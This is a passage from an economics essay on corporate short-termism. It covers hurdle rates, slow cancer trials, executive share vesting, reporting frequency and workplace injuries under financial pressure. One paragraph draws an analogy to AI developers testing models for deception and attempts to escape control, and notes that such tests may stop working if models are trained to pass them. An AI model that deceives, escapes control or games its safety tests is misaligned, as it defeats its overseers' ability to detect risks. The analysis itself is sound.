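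In the working-paper version of *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2023) counted a figure as a hurdle rate only if it was clearly the minimum return a firm required. In early 2014, for example, the software company Intuit said that its cost of capital was "about 9 or 9.5 percent" and that its hurdle was a 15% rate of return, which they recorded as 9.25% and 15%. Intuit had said earlier in the call that it invested only in opportunities yielding 15% or more. That remark alone would not have counted, because it could describe the return Intuit expected rather than the minimum it required. Because the rule is so strict, only about 1% of calls yield a hurdle rate. The firms that do appear are larger than other listed firms but similar on most other measures.

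The average hurdle rate was 15.7% and the average perceived cost of capital was 8.4%. Much of this 7-point gap arises because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle to compensate. Among hurdle rates that clearly applied to forecasts including all such overhead, the average was 11.4%, about 3 points above the perceived cost of capital. In *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) also put the average gap at 3 points, and report that in the United States it grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

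The gap grew partly because capital became cheaper and firms were slow to lower their hurdle rates. Most firms revise their estimate of the cost of capital within two years, but their hurdle rates hardly move in that time. When a firm's perceived cost of capital changes by one percentage point, its hurdle rate moves by only about 0.25 points over three to four years. The two move nearly one for one only over more than ten years. This slowness would also keep hurdle rates from rising when capital becomes more expensive, so it suggests inertia more than impatience.

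These stated rates are also related to how much firms invest. Gormsen and Huber find that when the gap is one percentage point wider, a firm's investment rate is 0.8 points lower the following year. This is a correlation, and a firm that sees few good projects might both raise its hurdle and invest less. But the link persists when they account for analysts' forecasts of the firm's cash flow, which makes that explanation less likely. The estimate covers investment in general, so it doesn't show whether projects with late benefits are affected most.

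### A saving 20 years away

Arithmetic suggests that they should. The project in the earlier example costs $10 million and has an expected saving of $100 million. Rates quoted on conference calls normally include inflation, so this time the $100 million is in the prices of the year when the saving arrives.

| Rate | Value today of $100 million in 20 years | Longest delay at which the project passes |
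|---|---|---|
| 8.4% (average perceived cost of capital) | $19.9 million | about 29 years |
| 9.25% (Intuit's cost of capital) | $17.0 million | about 26 years |
| 11.4% (average hurdle with all overhead counted) | $11.5 million | about 21 years |
| 15% (Intuit's hurdle) | $6.1 million | about 16 years |

The project is worth $7 million more than it costs at Intuit's 9.25% cost of capital, but almost $4 million less than it costs at the company's 15% hurdle rate. A benefit 20 years away has to be 2.8 times as large to justify the same investment at 15% as at 9.25%. The average firm that counts all its overhead would narrowly accept the project. If part of Intuit's 15% is an allowance for overhead, its real premium over the cost of capital is also smaller.

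Setting the hurdle rate above the cost of capital changes the decision only for a limited range of delays. With Intuit's figures, this project fails at the hurdle rate but passes at the cost of capital when the saving is between about 16 and 26 years away. It passes at both rates if the saving comes sooner and fails at both if it comes later.

Cheaper capital would help only slowly. If Intuit's cost of capital fell by two percentage points and it responded like the average firm, its hurdle rate would fall to 14.5% over three to four years. The saving would then be worth $6.7 million, compared with $8.7 million if Intuit cut its hurdle rate by the full two points.

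All of these figures apply only when the firm itself would collect the saving. If the loss would fall on outsiders who can't make the firm pay, a lower hurdle rate would not change its decision. None of these studies included questions about how executives weigh harm to outsiders, or about safety work that pays off after several decades. The longest delay in any of the questions described here is "more than five years", in Poterba and Summers's question about research.

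### Why firms set the bar so high

Managers may set a high hurdle rate for reasons other than impatience. Gormsen and Huber found 123 calls on which managers explained why their hurdle was above the cost of capital or why they had not lowered it. The most common reason, given by 59% of the firms, was that a high or stable hurdle signals a reliable investment strategy or high added value. In 2015 the packaging company Ball still used a 9% hurdle, although its cost of capital had fallen below 6%. If managers tend to expand the firm for their own benefit, as Jensen feared, a high hurdle that stops them may benefit shareholders even if it also blocks some good projects.

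Firms may also raise the hurdle because they distrust their own forecasts. Graham reports that internal forecasts are miscalibrated, and people who want a project approved have reason to exaggerate its benefits. Poterba and Summers point out that a higher hurdle corrects for this poorly because it penalises longer projects more. If staff overstate every payoff by 10%, the right correction is to take 9% off each forecast, however late the payoff. A firm with a 9.25% cost of capital could instead raise its hurdle to about 11.35%, which would correctly value a payoff in year 5. But compared with discounting at 9.25%, that rate takes 32% off a payoff in year 20, more than three times the correct amount. Raising the hurdle to cover overhead also penalises longer projects more, since it charges a 20-year project for 20 years of head-office costs whether or not the project causes any.

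A better defence of high hurdle rates is that a firm with too little cash or too few managers can't take on every project that beats its cost of capital. The finance chief of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan said in 2016 that its hurdle was 15% because it had limited capital. Gormsen and Huber also find wider gaps between hurdle rates and the cost of capital at firms with organisational constraints, which plausibly include a shortage of management time. But a high hurdle rate can favour fast projects over slower ones that are worth more. The $10 million safety project returns 12.2% a year over 20 years, so it fails at 15%, while a one-year project returning 20% passes. Discounted at Intuit's cost of capital, the safety project has a present value of $1.70 for each dollar spent, compared with $1.10 for the one-year project. Choosing the faster project makes sense only if the firm can keep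 reinvesting the proceeds at similar returns.

On the calls, 33% of the firms cited risk, the second most common explanation. The cost of capital already includes the compensation investors want for risk, but waiting can also have value if a firm can't undo an investment and expects to learn more soon. A higher hurdle rate roughly accounts for that. The argument is weaker for safety work because the danger continues while the firm waits. Preventing a disaster also works like insurance, since it pays off when the firm would otherwise be doing badly. Investors may therefore accept a lower return on such a project than on the rest of the firm, in which case adding a risk premium moves the rate in the wrong direction.

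Market power helps to explain which firms can keep a high hurdle rate. Gormsen and Huber find that firms facing little competition held their rates fairly steady after 2002 even as their capital became cheaper, while firms facing more competition lowered theirs. A firm that turns down profitable projects loses less if no rival can take them, though its shareholders still lose something. Competition may therefore both help and hinder safety work. It lowers hurdle rates, which favours projects with late benefits, but in the racing models it also makes firms lose more by pausing for safety.

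## Studies of investment when time pressure changes

A high hurdle rate suggests that a firm will avoid projects with late benefits, but it doesn't show which projects the firm turned down, and there is no register of research that was never done. Missing research is easier to identify for cancer drugs because doctors classify cancers by organ and by how far the disease has spread, and the resulting list of patient groups shows what research firms could have done. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, matched that list to a US registry of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011. They found far fewer trials for patients with long life expectancies, and hardly any that aimed to prevent cancer.

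### How long a cancer trial takes

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. For cancer, this usually means showing that patients live longer. A trial can show a difference soon if most patients die within a year, but it has to run much longer if most survive for ten years. A group's usual survival time therefore predicts how long a drug for that group will take to reach the market.

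Two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011, illustrate the difference. Cougar Biotechnology, a private firm, funded a trial of a drug for men whose cancer had already spread. The trial followed them for a median of 12.8 months, found that the drug added 3.9 months of life, and took three years in all. The government's National Cancer Institute funded the other trial, which studied men whose cancer was still confined to the prostate. It followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

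The same pattern runs through the whole registry.

| Patients or purpose | Five-year survival | Trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer | very poor | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | about 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised | about 70% | 6,083 |
| In situ (not yet invasive) | excellent | 152 |
| Prevention | not applicable | 523 |

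The number of prevention trials comes from a chart in the paper, while the text gives it as "less than 500". By either count, there were more than 30 trials for recurrent cancer for every prevention trial.

Budish and colleagues also divided the data more finely, into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. A group with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients widened the gap slightly. The gap also remained when they left out metastatic cancers, so a concentration of research on dying patients does not explain it.

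However, there are innocent explanations. Early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs, or patients who have them may be willing to pay less for treatment. Even a government that cared only about public welfare would prefer a drug that arrives sooner, other things being equal. To show that firms neglect slow research, the study needed evidence that delay deters them more than it should.

### What delay costs the firm and what it costs society

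Budish and colleagues define "more than it should" with a model. A firm has invented a drug and must decide whether to pay for trials. Let t be the number of years until the drug goes on sale and T the length of the patent. The patent clock starts at invention, because a firm that waited to file would risk losing the patent. Society's discount factor is δ, the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year, adjusted for the chance that something better replaces the drug. The firm's factor is ηδ, where η is below 1 if the firm is too impatient. With p as the chance that the trials succeed, the discounted years of protected sales are:

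firm's years = p × [(ηδ)^t − (ηδ)^T] / (1 − ηδ)

Society benefits for as long as the drug is useful, whether or not the patent has expired:

society's years = p × δ^t / (1 − δ)

The firm pays for the trials if its years multiplied by its yearly profit exceed the cost. The trials are worth doing for society if society's years multiplied by the drug's yearly social value exceed the same cost. A longer delay reduces both totals, and the important question is whether it reduces the firm's total faster than society's.

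The next table applies the formulas to a drug that takes 3 years to reach the market and one that takes 18, as in the two prostate trials. The assumptions are that society discounts at 7%, an impatient firm discounts at 15%, and no better drug ever comes along. Each entry is the firm's years as a percentage of society's.

| | 3-year delay | 18-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Endless patent, patient firm | 100% | 100% |
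| 20-year patent, patient firm | 68% | 13% |
| Endless patent, impatient firm | 40% | 14% |
| 20-year patent, impatient firm | 37% | 3% |

If the patent never expired and the firm were patient, the firm would value the slower drug at 36% of the faster one, exactly as society does. A 20-year patent leaves a perfectly patient firm with two years of protected sales from the slower drug. Impatience alone reduces the firm's incentive to develop that drug about as much as the patent's expiry does, and the two together nearly eliminate it.

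The example makes patents look somewhat worse than they are, because a 1984 US law restores up to five years of patent life to qualifying drugs, at half a year for each year in trials. For the slow drug and the patient firm, that would raise the share from 13% to 38%.

Drug companies also collect only part of a drug's social value even while they have protection. Budish and colleagues cite past estimates of between 2% and 20%. The shortfall is an externality that discourages research of every length, and it can also affect which projects firms choose. For example, no profit-seeking firm would run a costly trial of whether a particular exercise pattern prevents heart disease, since anyone could use the answer for free.

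### Cancers that give an early answer

If slow results deter firms, they should do more research where results come quickly, even when patients live long. In leukaemias and lymphomas, which are cancers of the blood and lymph system, doctors can tell from blood counts and bone marrow whether a drug is working. The FDA accepts these measures as surrogate endpoints, which are early measures that stand in for survival. In a sample of approved drugs, 92% of those for blood cancers were approved on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

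Blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate. Each extra 10 percentage points of five-year survival went with about 11% fewer trials among other cancers, but about 11% more among blood cancers.

Budish and colleagues found no significant difference in trials between blood cancers and other cancers among patients who die quickly, for whom a surrogate saves little time. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should attract more trials even for these patients, so the result is good evidence against a general scientific advantage. It can't rule out that slow-moving blood cancers in particular offered better opportunities than slow-moving tumours, and the sample contains few blood cancers. From the comparison of blood cancers with other cancers, Budish and colleagues estimate that each year of delay cuts research by between 7% and 23%.

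Society also gains when trials finish sooner, so these results do not yet prove that firms are making a mistake from society's point of view. A second test therefore compares firms with public funders, who do not depend on patents or share prices. Both run fewer trials for patients with longer survival, but the decline is steeper for firms. An extra 10 percentage points of five-year survival was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known funder, all were public except six recorded as lasting more than 60 years, which look like typing errors.

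Public funders are an imperfect standard for what society would choose. The comparison exaggerates firms' shortfall if public funders deliberately fill gaps that firms leave, and understates it if they mostly test new uses for existing drugs, because their trials would then resemble private ones. About half the trials also have no recorded funder, but this would bias the result only if firms hid their role more often for some survival times than for others.

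The history of cancer prevention drugs fits this pattern. By 2015, the FDA had approved six drugs or vaccine types to prevent cancer, but no firm had brought one to market with its own money and without relying on a surrogate endpoint. Public money paid for the main trials of two, including tamoxifen for breast cancer. The other four relied on surrogates. Makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, showed that their products prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, so they did not have to wait for cancers to develop.

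### What 890,000 life-years measures

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life patients lost because of slow trials. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, and the gap was widest where patients had initially lived longest. If survival for other cancers had improved in the same way, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In the data, surviving at least five years corresponds to 8.1 extra years of life, so the estimated loss is about 1.07 years per patient, or about 890,000 life-years across all the Americans diagnosed in 2003.

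At $100,000 per life-year, the loss is $89 billion for that one year's patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or from about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years, so the estimate is very rough. The present value of the losses to all later patients depends heavily on the discount rate. Budish and colleagues use 5% and assume that patient numbers grow by 1% a year, which gives $2.2 trillion. At 2%, the same calculation gives $8.9 trillion.

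The 890,000 figure measures the total loss from long trials, not just the loss from corporate short-termism. Some of that loss would remain even if every firm were perfectly patient and patents never expired. Even a patient government would fund more research if it could see the results in three years instead of 18.

The study also doesn't show how much of the firms' extra reluctance comes from short-termism and how much from patents. Both make slow drugs unattractive, and every test in the paper would come out the same way if only one of them had an effect. Other research doesn't resolve this. Studies of patent reforms have found surprisingly little evidence that stronger patents lead to more research, which might favour short-termism as the explanation. But interviews and industry practice suggest that patents matter far more for drugs than for most products. Heidi Williams, who wrote the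 paper with Budish and Roin, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

The distinction affects which remedies would work. Starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale would remove the patent problem but would not make an impatient firm more patient. Subsidies for slow research, or valid surrogate endpoints, would help in either case. The distinction also affects how far the result applies elsewhere. Most safety work that pays off late produces nothing to patent, so the closest comparison within medicine may be the exercise trial that no firm would run.

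### When an early measure can stand in for a late outcome

Surrogates are the most useful idea that safety work can borrow from this study, but they must be used carefully. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein whose level in the blood tends to rise with the extent of prostate cancer. PSA does not cause the cancer's damage, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. Similarly, a measure that predicts an outcome well can stop predicting it once a firm tries to change the measure itself.

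The same can happen to a safety metric. A chemical plant might count small leaks because they share causes with large explosions, such as corroded pipes. Replacing the pipes reduces both, but persuading workers not to report leaks reduces only the count. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees move their effort to whatever the employer measures, so they would be expected to use the second method if it were cheaper.

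Finding out which measures to trust can take decades. The US government's Framingham Heart Study followed people for many years and linked high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol to heart disease, which later trials helped confirm. Drug companies could then win approval by showing that a drug lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, and almost all the main heart drugs reached the market this way. If one company had paid for Framingham, most of the benefit would have gone to its competitors, which is a good argument for funding such research publicly.

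AI developers have a harder version of the problem. They can test today's models for deception or attempts to escape control, and use the results as an early sign of how later systems will behave. But nobody can yet check whether the results predict that behavior, as the Framingham study did for cholesterol and heart disease, because the later systems don't exist. A test may also lose its value if developers train models to pass it.

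An early measure also has to bring someone a reward. A surrogate works for drug companies because FDA approval lets them start selling. A plant's owner gains little from knowing in year 2 that the plant is safer if the saving still arrives in year 50, unless an insurer cuts the premium or a regulator cuts a charge when the measure improves. The FDA has a procedure that reduces the risk of rewarding a company too early. Since 1992 it has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company carries out further studies. If those fail, the FDA can quickly take the drug off the market. An insurer could similarly give a discount now and charge it back later if the hazard has not fallen.

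### Listed firms, private firms and executives' shares

Patents affect both listed and private firms, so comparing the two is a more direct way to study short-termism. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched listed US firms with private firms of similar size in the same industry. They assumed that private firms with few owners face less pressure for quick results. The private firms invested roughly 7% of their assets a year, against about 4% for the listed ones, and responded much more strongly when opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as stock market pressure would predict.

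The gap is strikingly large, but it covers physical assets and leaves out research. Firms also choose whether to list, so those that do may differ in ways that matching cannot remove. Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, used US tax returns and found instead that listed firms invested more overall than comparable private ones, especially in research. Budish and colleagues mention a study by Shai Bernstein in which listed firms pursued lower-quality research than private ones, though it did not directly measure how long the research took to pay off. Because these results conflict, the safest reading is that listing affects what kind of investment firms make, and that nobody has shown it to reduce the total.

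Executive pay allows a more precise test because it varies within the same firm. Companies often give executives shares that they can't sell until a set date, when the shares "vest". Executives whose shares are about to vest care more about the current share price, which in Stein's model is enough to tempt them to cut investment. Boards set vesting dates years ahead, so the number of shares vesting now should have little to do with how good the firm's current opportunities are.

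*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that investment grows more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares are vesting. In a 2013 draft, growth in research spending was lower when the chief executive was at the 75th percentile of vesting shares than at the 25th. The difference was about 0.11% of total assets, or $11 million for a company with $10 billion in assets, and was more than a third of the average growth in research spending. Boards may sometimes time vesting to match the end of a project, when spending would fall anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

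Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied about 800 shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. They compared firms where a proposal narrowly passed with firms where one narrowly failed. Whether a proposal gets 51% or 49% of the vote is close to chance, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Passing a proposal raised the firm's share price by about 1%. Afterwards, the firms that passed one innovated more and scored better on their relations with employees and the environment.

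For safety, this is the most encouraging of the results on pay, because some of the benefits reached people other than shareholders. The rise in the share price also suggests that investors thought the managers had been too short-sighted. But close votes are a small part of the sample and may come from unusual firms, and better ratings for environmental conduct are weak evidence that fewer people will die in 30 years' time. Long-term pay also usually depends on results three to five years ahead. That could lead a firm to replace corroded pipes, but it gives executives little reason to fund work whose benefits come after they retire.

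### Reporting twice a year

Another way to relieve pressure on managers is to make them report less often. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) studied US companies from 1950 to 1970, as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Because companies switched at different times, the paper could compare those that had just started to report more often with those whose reporting had not changed. Investment fell substantially at the companies that reported more often.

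A newer test, from Britain, gave a different result. Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no detectable change in investment when the rule began. After the rule ended, barely 10% of UK-listed companies stopped reporting quarterly, according to research described by AJ Bell Investcentre. Any effect of ending it on investment would therefore have been hard to detect.

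Both findings can be right. Investors in the 1950s had few other sources of news about a company, so an extra report may have made a big difference. British companies could meet the 2007 rule with a short written statement, while US quarterly reports contain full accounts and so put more pressure on managers.

On May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed to let companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones (Atkins 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*). Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, presented the plan as part of an effort to get more companies to join the stock market and stay on it. The SEC expects a company that switches to save about $198,000 a year in direct costs, according to Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*.

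The SEC had not adopted its semiannual reporting rule by late November 2026. The SEC's page *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) is headed "Proposed Rule", and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described a proposal on November 24. The public comment period ended on July 6, and the commissioners must vote again before the rule can take effect. SEC rules have taken about 18 months on average to go from proposal to final version, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review* (2026). At that pace, a decision would come around November 2027, although Atkins has promised to move faster.

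Supporters argue that the plan would help to reduce short-termism, as FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing, told the SEC. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them against the plan. The comments show strong feeling among people who wrote in, many of them at a campaign's request, but they don't show how investment would respond.

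Some opponents of half-yearly reporting accept that short-termism is a problem but doubt that reporting less often would cure it. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund blames executives' pay and the threat from activist hedge funds, and quotes a study of UK companies that found half-yearly reporting was "not an effective remedy". In a survey of members of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 85% said that pay and incentives matter more for long-term decisions than how often a company reports, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group, reviewed the academic work and found the benefits of half-yearly reporting unclear.

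The British experience is probably the better guide, because the US plan is also optional. *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), an article by lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, expects many companies that switch to keep publishing important financial information every quarter, at least at first. If they do, their managers will still have quarterly targets to meet. At companies that do stop reporting quarterly, the change would mainly help spending that managers now put off from one quarter to the next, including maintenance. A project that takes 20 years to pay off would still go through 39 reports before its payoff, down from 79.

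### How large can the problem be?

Mark Roe and the economist Steven Kaplan accept that some managers cut good investments to meet a target, but doubt that this does much harm to the economy as a whole. In *Missing the Target* (2022), Roe lists the effects a serious problem should have had. US companies' research spending should have fallen, but it has risen. Investment should have weakened more in the United States than in countries where stock markets have less influence, but it has not clearly done so. Investors should have refused to back companies whose profits lie far in the future, but they have put very high values on some technology firms that earned little for years.

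Kaplan argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics have been warning since around 1980 that US firms were sacrificing their future, long enough for the damage to show. If the critics had been right, corporate profits should be low by now, but profits have been high by historical standards. Kaplan adds that venture capital and private equity funds, which can hold a company for years without worrying about quarterly results, should have earned very high returns from the good projects that listed firms rejected. Their returns have not been consistently high enough to support the critics' claim.

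Fortune (2025) published a simpler version of the argument, noting that Amazon, Google and Meta report every quarter and still spend billions on long-term projects. Their spending on AI has since grown much larger. But all three are very profitable, and the founders of two of them control enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders, so their spending is weak evidence of how an ordinary firm behaves under pressure.

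Roe and Kaplan's evidence is strong against the claim that short-termism has crippled American business. It is much weaker on research or safety work with very long delays, because total spending can be high even when firms neglect such work. Firms and governments ran tens of thousands of cancer trials but about 500 on prevention, and national research spending would have looked healthy throughout. Private funds don't fill this gap either, because a venture capital fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years, so an 18-year trial suits it no better than it suits a listed company.

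Profits are an even poorer guide to harm that falls on outsiders. A company that slowly poisons its neighbours may report higher profits for decades and so pass Kaplan's test easily. Roe's distinction between such harm and short-termism still holds, but record profits aren't evidence that a firm has done its safety work.

The problem with this answer to the sceptics is that if high profits and rising research budgets never count against short-termism, it is hard to say what evidence would. The narrower studies offer a better reply because they could have found no effect but did find one. When a chief executive's shares vest, research growth is lower by about 0.1% of assets, and firms' reluctance to fund slow cancer trials is about 1.5 times that of public funders. Effects of that size are easily consistent with Roe and Kaplan's totals. They would still matter a good deal if the missing projects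 were the ones that prevent disasters, but none of these studies measured whether they were.

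## Financial pressure and injuries at work

Studies of short-termism usually measure what firms spend, but few firms track what they spend on safety, which is spread across maintenance, training, supervision and the working time that careful procedures take. Injuries are easier to count. US safety law requires many employers to log every injury that needs more than first aid, and government agencies have collected these logs from individual factories, warehouses and shops. Researchers can use them to see whether more people got hurt when a firm came under financial pressure, even without knowing which budget managers cut. The main weakness of the logs is that employers fill them in themselves.

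### Firms that only just meet the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied injuries at firms that met analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. This group should include many firms that strained to meet the forecast, along with some that did so by luck. The paper compared them with firms that missed the forecast or beat it by more. The injury records, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011.

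Firms that just met the earnings forecast had an injury rate roughly 12% higher than the others. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives the median rates as 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in this group and 3.69 in the rest. We would expect this pattern if managers were pushing to reach a target. It does not fit two other explanations well. If badly run firms had more accidents and lower profits, injury rates should be highest among firms that missed their forecasts, and if busy firms had more accidents, rates should be highest among firms that beat their forecasts easily.

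Caskey and Ozel found signs of two ways that pressure to meet earnings forecasts could lead to injuries. At firms that just met the forecast, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen unusually far, which may reflect cuts to training and supervision. Injuries were also higher where each worker produced more. Caskey and Ozel explain in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that precautions take time and longer hours leave less time for rest. The finance chiefs who told Graham and colleagues that they might cut spending to meet a target described only the first way, but speeding up work can also injure people when the safety budget stays the same.

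The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in three settings:

- **Unions.** Unions negotiate safety rules and enforce them. Among firms that just met the forecast, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence, according to UCLA Anderson Review.
- **Workers' compensation.** Employers buy this insurance to cover injured staff, and a poor safety record raises the premium. Injury rates at these firms were 4.8% lower in states where premiums were high.
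- **Government contracts.** Public bodies often restrict bids from firms with poor safety records, and the link was weaker among firms that did a lot of government business.

In all three settings, an injury costs the firm more, or managers are more likely to notice the cost. The comparisons suggest that a firm facing the same quarterly target can take more care if injuries are expensive enough. They don't prove that unions or premiums protected workers, because unionised industries differ from others in many ways.

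### Pressure from short sellers

Managers can influence how close they come to a forecast, so a better test would use pressure they did not choose. Short sellers are one possible source. They borrow a company's shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Qian, Crilly and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Selling Pressure and Workplace Safety*, used a natural experiment and concluded that pressure from short sellers causes more injuries. Crilly, in *Go long to resist short selling*, puts the increase at about 10% and argues that strong unions and long-term investors help firms resist the pressure.

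*Capital market frictions and human capital investment* also found a significant rise in injuries, using a trial called Regulation SHO. From May 2005 to July 2007, the SEC lifted certain restrictions on short selling for a randomly chosen third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. The trial is weaker evidence than random selection would normally provide, because the restrictions hardly mattered by then. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC’s Short-Sale Experiment*, note that the stricter of them delayed short sales by only minutes. They found no sign that lifting the restrictions led to more shares being sold short or to lower share prices. They also found no managers objecting to the trial in the business press or in letters to the SEC.

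More than 60 papers nevertheless attribute effects to the short-selling trial, including cuts in workplace safety. Black and colleagues re-examined four prominent papers on other outcomes and found minimal support for the reported effects, but they did not re-run the injury results. Until someone does, the findings on short selling deserve little weight, because it is hard to see how such a small change in trading rules could have led to injuries.

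### Shortage of cash

A firm may also skip safety work that it knows to be worthwhile because it cannot raise the money. A patient owner who was equally short of money might do the same, so this is different from short-termism. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked government injury data from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 listed firms. They mainly compared the same workplace in different years. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. The equivalent increase was 6.5% for injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day.

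Injuries were related to debt in the previous two years but not to later debt, so accidents are unlikely to have driven firms to borrow. Some other change at the firm could still explain both the debt and the injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events, probably unrelated to safety, that changed how much cash firms had.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Effect on cash | Change in injury rate, scaled to a large change in cash flow |
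|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004, which cut the tax on foreign profits brought home from 35% to 5.25% | Those of firms with foreign profits | More | 8.7% lower |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those of firms with a lot of debt falling due | Less | 11.9% higher |
| Oil price rises, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | More | 8.4% lower |

The last column shows the estimated effect of a change in cash flow worth about 15% of the firm's assets, but the actual changes were smaller. The tax holiday gave the average affected firm a little over a quarter of that amount and lowered injuries by about 2%. The crisis comparison is the weakest, because injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the crisis began. The oil comparison includes only 19 oil-producing firms. Still, all three effects are in the same direction, and the events mostly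 affected different firms, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain them all.

Shavell's argument about firms that cannot pay for the harm they do is a poor explanation here, because most workplace injuries are sprains, cuts, bruises and the like, which even a struggling listed company can afford to compensate.

A shortage of cash is harder to separate from pressure to report good earnings, because lower profits bring both. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) offers a way to tell them apart, using 13 increases and 20 cuts in US state taxes on company profits. After an increase, injury rates rose by 6% compared with workplaces in states where the tax had not changed, and by 9.4% compared with those just across the state border. Tax cuts had no similar effect.

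The average tax increase was only 0.8 percentage points, or $80,000 for a workplace with $10 million in taxable profit, which is unlikely to leave a listed firm unable to pay for training. The effect was also strongest at firms that barely met their forecasts and in industries with weak unions. This looks more like managers protecting reported profit than firms running out of money. If cash were all that mattered, the tax cuts should have made workplaces safer, as the 2004 tax holiday seems to have done. Both causes probably matter, but a shortage of cash probably matters more at heavily indebted firms, where Cohn and Wardlaw found the strongest response to the tax holiday and to oil prices.

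Cutting safety to meet a target is short-termism only if it harms the firm's own shareholders. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a firm's value is 6.1% lower when its injury rate is one standard deviation higher, and that each injury costs the firm about $99,000. They advise taking the second figure "with a grain of salt". The link between injuries and value may not be causal, since bad management could cause both injuries and a low share price. A study of 25 years of records from Oregon employers, described in Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, found instead that safer employers were less likely to stay in business. If neglecting safety helps a firm survive, some managers who neglect it are benefiting their shareholders while putting workers at risk.

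### After a buyout

If quarterly targets cause some of these injuries, the injury rate should fall when a company leaves the stock market. In a private-equity buyout, an investment fund buys a whole company, mostly with borrowed money that the company must then repay. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) followed 395 workplaces of listed US firms that such funds bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared each with up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after.

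Yearly injuries at bought-out firms fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%, relative to the comparison group. The fall began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Unannounced OSHA inspections also found fewer violations, which suggests that the fall was not just a change in reporting. The result is more striking because buyouts add debt, which was associated with more injuries in the earlier study. The improvement was smaller where debt rose more, although that estimate is imprecise.

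Several details suggest that the new owners relieved short-term pressure. Injuries fell more at firms that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often. Injuries did not fall at companies already private when the funds bought them. A former private-equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that funds sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years to pay for improvements, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment".

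Cohn and colleagues still call this interpretation speculative. The new owners also collected more data and watched operations more closely, which could prevent accidents whatever the planning horizon. The sample of private companies covered only 108 workplaces. Heavy analyst coverage is also an ambiguous sign of pressure, because analysts set the targets that managers strain to meet but also ask them awkward questions. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries and discussed safety more on their earnings calls.

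Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at coal mines got worse under owners listed on the stock market, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated where shareholders probably found it hard to see what managers were doing, as Stein's model would predict. It was also concentrated where the previous private owner had stronger local ties. Those owners may have been more patient, or may have cared more about miners who were their neighbours.

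### Why nursing homes went the other way

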